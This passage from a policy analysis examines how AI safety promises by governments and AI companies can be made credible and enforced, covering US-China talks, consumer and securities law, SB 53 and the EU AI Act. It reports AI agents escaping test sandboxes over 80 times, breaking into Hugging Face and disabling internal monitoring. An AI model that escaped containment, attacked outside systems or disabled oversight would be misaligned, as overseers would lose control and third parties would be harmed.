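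United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round and said preparations were going through the same trade channel as before. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had earlier described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

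Outsiders can check whether the two governments met, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the governments use the channel for reporting incidents properly. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and the Chinese government told nobody, Americans would hear nothing, just as they would if no agent had escaped.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him first applying it to "any military decisions that SI makes" and then, more narrowly, saying that a person must take part before either country starts a "major military operation". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the first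 version but probably not the second.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in control of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said more broadly that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

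A promise in this form gives voters very little to enforce. They would have to rely on one official's account of a private conversation, and armies don't publish how their weapons choose targets. Xi and President Biden had agreed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is equally hard to verify, but it was a little better because both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

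The agreement could still be useful, even though voters could not tell if either government broke it. If officers on both sides begin to discuss which decisions a machine must not make, they may avoid a dangerous misunderstanding.

### Leaders who don't face elections

Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, since voters can remove a leader. If he was right, a Chinese promise on AI would be less credible than an American one. Jessica Weeks disputed Fearon's view in a 2008 article on autocratic audience costs. She argued that most authoritarian leaders depend on senior party members, generals or relatives who can remove them, and that these elites can punish a leader for backing down much as voters can.

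The elites must be able to coordinate against a leader who backs down, they must dislike the retreat, and foreigners must be able to see that a leader could lose power this way. Weeks examined how often the target of a military threat responded with military action of its own, and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. The exceptions were mainly regimes where one person controlled the elites instead of depending on them. Downes and Sechser consider the standard dispute databases unsuitable for this question, and their objection applies to Weeks's results too, but their own data also showed no democratic advantage.

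China may no longer meet the conditions. It abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and many scholars think power has become more concentrated in Xi's hands since then. American officials would struggle to identify who could remove him for breaking a promise on AI.

Elites can punish a leader for breaking a promise to another government only if they know about the breach. Senior officials are better placed than the public to learn that a laboratory skipped its tests, because they can demand confidential documents. But they would need experts to interpret the documents, and the experts may work for the laboratory or for the leader. Elites may also approve of the breach. A general who wants the most capable system as soon as possible has no reason to punish a leader for letting a laboratory skip its tests.

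Jessica Chen Weiss described a different mechanism in a 2013 article on nationalist protest in China. Street protests against a foreign country are dangerous for an authoritarian government because the crowd may turn on its own leaders and is hard to disperse once it has grown. A government that allows such protests shows that it would face trouble at home if it gave way, while one that stops them early shows that it wants to compromise. Weiss contrasts 1999, when China permitted large demonstrations after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, with 2001, when it prevented protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane.

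Crowds protest over a bombed embassy or a dead pilot, but nobody is likely to protest because a laboratory tested a model for two weeks instead of six. Nationalist protesters also usually demand toughness. They would be more likely to punish a leader for accepting limits on Chinese AI than for breaking them. Letting them protest would therefore make a promise of restraint harder to keep.

The 2001 case is more relevant to AI. If Beijing silenced nationalists who were attacking an AI agreement, Washington could reasonably infer that Xi wanted the agreement to survive. But silencing them wouldn't create a penalty for secretly ignoring the agreement later. American voters can remove their president, but they are no more able than Chinese protesters to verify a technical promise.

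### The other government as the audience

The public's inability to check these promises may not matter much if the government that received them can punish a breach itself. That government has a direct interest in whether its rival keeps its word, employs people to find out, and can respond without persuading millions of voters. Even domestic opinion depends partly on the threat of foreign retaliation. In another follow-up by Chaudoin, with about 500 respondents, approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether the objection to the import restrictions was that they broke a promise, that a court would rule them illegal or that Europe would retaliate. Only the effect of expected retaliation was statistically significant, and only barely.

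A promise is self-enforcing when (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *s* × *C* > *B*. Making the promise to a foreign government mainly raises *s*, the chance that the audience acts on a breach. In the earlier example, the gain was 100, the punishment was 1,000 and there were no false accusations. An apathetic public couldn't deter a breach at all in that case, but a rival government that acts on nine in ten of the breaches it recognises needs to recognise only about one in nine.

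This is too optimistic if the breach produces a lasting advantage. A country that secretly builds a much stronger system may no longer care whether its rival retaliates. If the loss from retaliation falls to 200, the rival has to recognise more than half of all breaches to deter them.

How many broken promises a government can detect depends on what was promised. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said it violated a treaty on missile defence, and Soviet leaders admitted in 1989 that it did. Over the same years the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, although it had joined the treaty banning such weapons. An outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale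 of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Like the radar station, a large data centre is visible to satellites, which can see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. A skipped safety test is harder to detect because, as with the work inside the biological laboratories, only an insider, an intercepted message or an inspector could reveal it. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on the size of data centres much more easily than a promise about how AI companies test the models they train there.

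A government that finds a breach may keep quiet to protect its source, so neither the rival's public nor other countries that might have joined in the criticism learn of it. It may also take years to act. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating their treaty on medium-range missiles, but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. Leaving punished Russia to some extent, but it also freed both countries to build the missiles.

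Retaliating in kind over AI safety also harms the country that retaliates. If China stopped testing its models and the United States responded by stopping too, Americans would face more danger than before. The United States would do better to withhold something that matters mainly to China, such as access to advanced chips.

The United States and China already retaliate against each other over chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips, including through data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. Chinese officials could react quickly because the American rules were public.

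The United States didn't restrict chip sales to China over a broken safety promise, and the restrictions make chips less useful for enforcing such promises. If China can't buy the best chips however carefully it tests its models, the United States can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for verified testing, but Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their technological lead. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, so either side might cancel a round of talks because of a dispute over chips or minerals. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether that side had abandoned its promise on AI or was only bargaining over trade.

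## When the law gives force to a public promise

The public often can't find out whether an AI company kept a safety promise, and may not act even when it does. Regulators and prosecutors can demand a company's records, and pursuing breaches is their job. They can sometimes act without a law that tells companies what to promise. In the United States, an AI company can largely choose what to say about its safety tests, but if it describes them falsely, it may break general laws against misleading customers or investors. Some newer laws also require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for not following it.

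| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders; for prosecutors, also up to $2,500 per violation |
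| Federal securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | A misleading statement that matters to investors, and sometimes intent or recklessness | Compensation for investors' losses; fines |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A developer broke its own framework or misled people about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | A developer failed in its legal duties, such as reducing severe risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

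### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a company for misleading consumers without proving that it meant to deceive them. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their privacy promises. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages would disappear, although recipients had easy ways to keep them. In 2014 it settled with the FTC and agreed to 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy programme. No law had required Snapchat to offer disappearing messages, but the FTC could act because the company had told its customers that it did.

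A first offence of this kind seldom brings a fine. The company usually accepts an order, and the FTC can fine it if it later breaks that order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company might therefore lose little the first time the FTC catches it making a false safety claim, and far more the second time.

Claims about what a company does now are easier to enforce than promises about the future. "We test every model before release" becomes false when the company releases an untested model. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was deceptive when made only if the company didn't intend to keep it or had no good reason to think it could. A promise to be "safe by design" is probably too vague for a court to call false. Companies therefore face the most legal risk when they report that they are keeping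 their promises. The White House Accord has no penalties, but a signatory that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor could face a deception case.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An official said the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). Keith (2026) noted the next day in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

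Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget thinks is more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulating it.

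States have their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes the contrast between the company's safety messages and its record as a central part of the complaint. Eight more states sued in October. Their cases mainly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, but they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately (Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). Arkansas also wants to restrict OpenAI's testing of advanced AI until the company adds safeguards (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

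California's lawsuit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, comes closest to testing a promise about severe risks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had also described its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, as secure enough to prevent real-world damage. The state says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its internal policies.

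OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The allegations are unproven. If the state proves them, pointing to other companies that lost control of their agents won't help OpenAI much, because the deception claim is about how OpenAI described its own safeguards.

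The possible penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000. The court could instead count every misleading message that reached the public. California courts did something similar in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants and arrived at a penalty of about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, either of which could cost the company more than the penalty.

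### Promises to investors

Investors have sued over safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had broken safety rules, but its shareholders sued on the claim that it had misled them about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million.

The rules against securities fraud also cover sales of private shares, but private companies have fewer investors, who can often negotiate for information. When a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement describing its business and risks. Buyers can sue over a misleading statement in that document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Thousands of investors can sue together over later statements, but they must usually show that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

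Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, already have listed shares. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* cites reports that trading could begin around Thanksgiving, on 26 November, but says nobody could buy the shares until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, declared the statement effective. OpenAI filed confidentially in June (Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*), but by September it had delayed its listing and was looking for private money (Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026)).

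For a company of Anthropic's size, the sums could be large. Nairametrics cites estimates that the listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion falsely says it has completed its promised tests, and its shares fall by 2% when the truth comes out. Shareholders lose $30 billion on paper. If a tenth of the shares belong to people who bought them at the inflated price, those people lose $3 billion. Investors usually settle for much less than they claim, but a tenth of $3 billion would still be $300 million.

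A securities suit over a broken safety promise only works if investors dislike the breach. If they are pleased that the company skipped its tests and launched early, the share price won't fall when they find out, and they will have no losses to sue over. Securities law protects the people who bought the shares, so it helps the public only when investors object to the same thing the public does.

Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors. Anthropic's registration statement contains about 94 pages of risks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The statement warns that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An investor who later sues because a model misbehaved will have to explain why this warning wasn't enough. But the federal appeals court that covers California has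 held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened.

A warning that helps a company defend itself against its investors may be used against it in another lawsuit. On 12 November, two days after Anthropic amended its registration statement, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the insurance industry to cover. The groups use such statements to argue that the companies know how dangerous their products are and have no realistic plan to control them. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that executives should say less about danger in interviews,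 while keeping the warnings that securities law encourages.

### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the developer:

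- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks when a model reaches them;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects its model weights;
- responds to serious safety incidents;
- manages risks from models that it uses only internally.

California doesn't set the thresholds. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

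New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits every year from 2028, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. This fills an important gap, because prosecutors in California and New York usually need some reason for suspicion before asking for records. But the audits may achieve little if auditors only check procedures, as Responsible Care's certifiers seem to have done.

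The EU combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this, for example by writing a safety framework, sending it to the Commission's AI Office and reporting on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

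A company that signs the code and ignores it doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. For a company with an annual turnover of $70 billion, roughly the revenue that Axios reported for OpenAI in September, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, compared with SB 53's $1 million.

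### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. Under SB 53, any failure by OpenAI to follow the framework would be a violation, so the argument about what the framework meant now had legal consequences.

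OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It repeated that only highly autonomous models needed the safeguards and said that indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

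The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no official finding on the allegation has become public. The cover page of the state's November complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The omission doesn't mean that the state rejected the Midas Project's argument. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can let a prosecutor rely on violations of other laws. It also covers misleading statements that have nothing to do with a safety framework, and judges have interpreted it for decades.

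A court that heard the allegation would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have complied, even if many outsiders had read the text differently. SB 53 also excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. An unclear framework therefore makes it harder to prove either that a company broke its promise or that it lied about keeping it.

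### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If a clear promise can lead to a fine and a vague one can't, a company's lawyers will prefer the vague one. Suppose a developer thinks that a precise testing promise will bring in customers worth $5 million. It intends to keep the promise, but sees a 10% chance that a mistake or a disputed definition will lead to a lawsuit costing $80 million. The expected legal cost is $8 million, so it promises "appropriate testing" instead. A developer that never meant to run the tests would have even more reason to choose the vague wording. The law would then reduce false promises by leading companies to make vaguer ones.

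The evidence from the frameworks is mixed. Google removed its list of forbidden AI uses in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025. Both changes came months before SB 53 became law, so they can't have been responses to its duties, although the companies may have expected some kind of regulation. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic blamed its competitors, and it had been revising the policy since 2024. In April 2026 it also gave its outside trust more power over external reviews, which is hard to explain if it was only trying to reduce its legal risk.

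Anthropic provided better evidence in December 2025. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. There is a legitimate reason to keep the two separate, since a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine whenever one proves unworkable. But the separation also lets a company make modest promises in the document the law enforces and more impressive ones in the document the public hears about. The voluntary document still carries some legal risk, because a company that falsely claims to follow it can mislead customers or investors.

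The usual reply to the objection is that the law can require companies' commitments to address certain subjects. A developer covered by SB 53, for example, has to explain in its framework how it protects its model weights from theft. But a company can still promise very little about a required subject. A developer that must describe how it uses outside assessors could probably comply by writing that it consults them when it thinks that would be useful. California has taken a similar approach to websites since 2004, requiring commercial sites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy with certain contents and to follow it. Such policies are now almost universal, but many mainly reserve broad rights to use people's data.

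The European approach answers the objection better. A company that signs nothing still has to assess and reduce severe risks, so it gains much less by promising less. But the law has to set some of the requirements itself, and someone has to decide how much risk reduction is enough.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which is when OpenAI's own agents escaped. A company that voluntarily promises such monitoring takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by making no promise. Requiring every developer to do the monitoring would remove that disadvantage.

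### How publicity and legal evidence feed each other

Prosecutors often learn about possible breaches from the news. On 4 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about it. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. The group said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

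California opened a formal investigation into the attack and then demanded more information about OpenAI's security incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state included this in its complaint, which allowed reporters to tell the public. The count is OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK cautions that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But the investigation still gave people a much better idea of how often OpenAI's controls had failed than one famous attack could.

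Even a legal demand doesn't guarantee an answer. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state complains that OpenAI otherwise sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A lawsuit gives the state more power, because each side can ask the court to make the other hand over relevant documents and have its executives answer questions under oath. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that Bonta's office also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, so employees can report a broken promise to the state as well as to a newspaper.

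Prosecutors also need to understand what they receive. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

The findings of an official investigation may deter companies more than the fine does. Suppose, as before, that a company gains $100 million by breaking a promise and would lose $1 billion if its audience punished it. If the audience recognises one breach in ten and acts on half of those, the company expects to lose $50 million and breaks the promise. Now suppose investigations raise the share of breaches the audience recognises to three in ten, and each of these also leads to a $1 million fine. The fines add only $300,000 to the company's expected loss, but the expected loss from public punishment rises to $150 million, which is enough to make the company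 keep its promise.

Because prosecutors follow the news, they may concentrate on whichever company had the most conspicuous accident. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI has some merit, because a company whose agents broke into an organisation less watchful than Hugging Face might have attracted no attention. Prosecutors can also use a company's candour against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. That gives companies another reason to withhold bad results, which would leave prosecutors more dependent on subpoenas.

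The public doesn't automatically see what a lawsuit uncovers. Courts can keep trade secrets sealed, and many cases end in a settlement before trial. When Minnesota settled with the cigarette makers in 1998, it made them open millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers have used those documents ever since. California could ask OpenAI for a similar release, with dangerous technical details removed. If the state settles for only money and a promise to do better, the public may never learn what happened in most of the 80 incidents.
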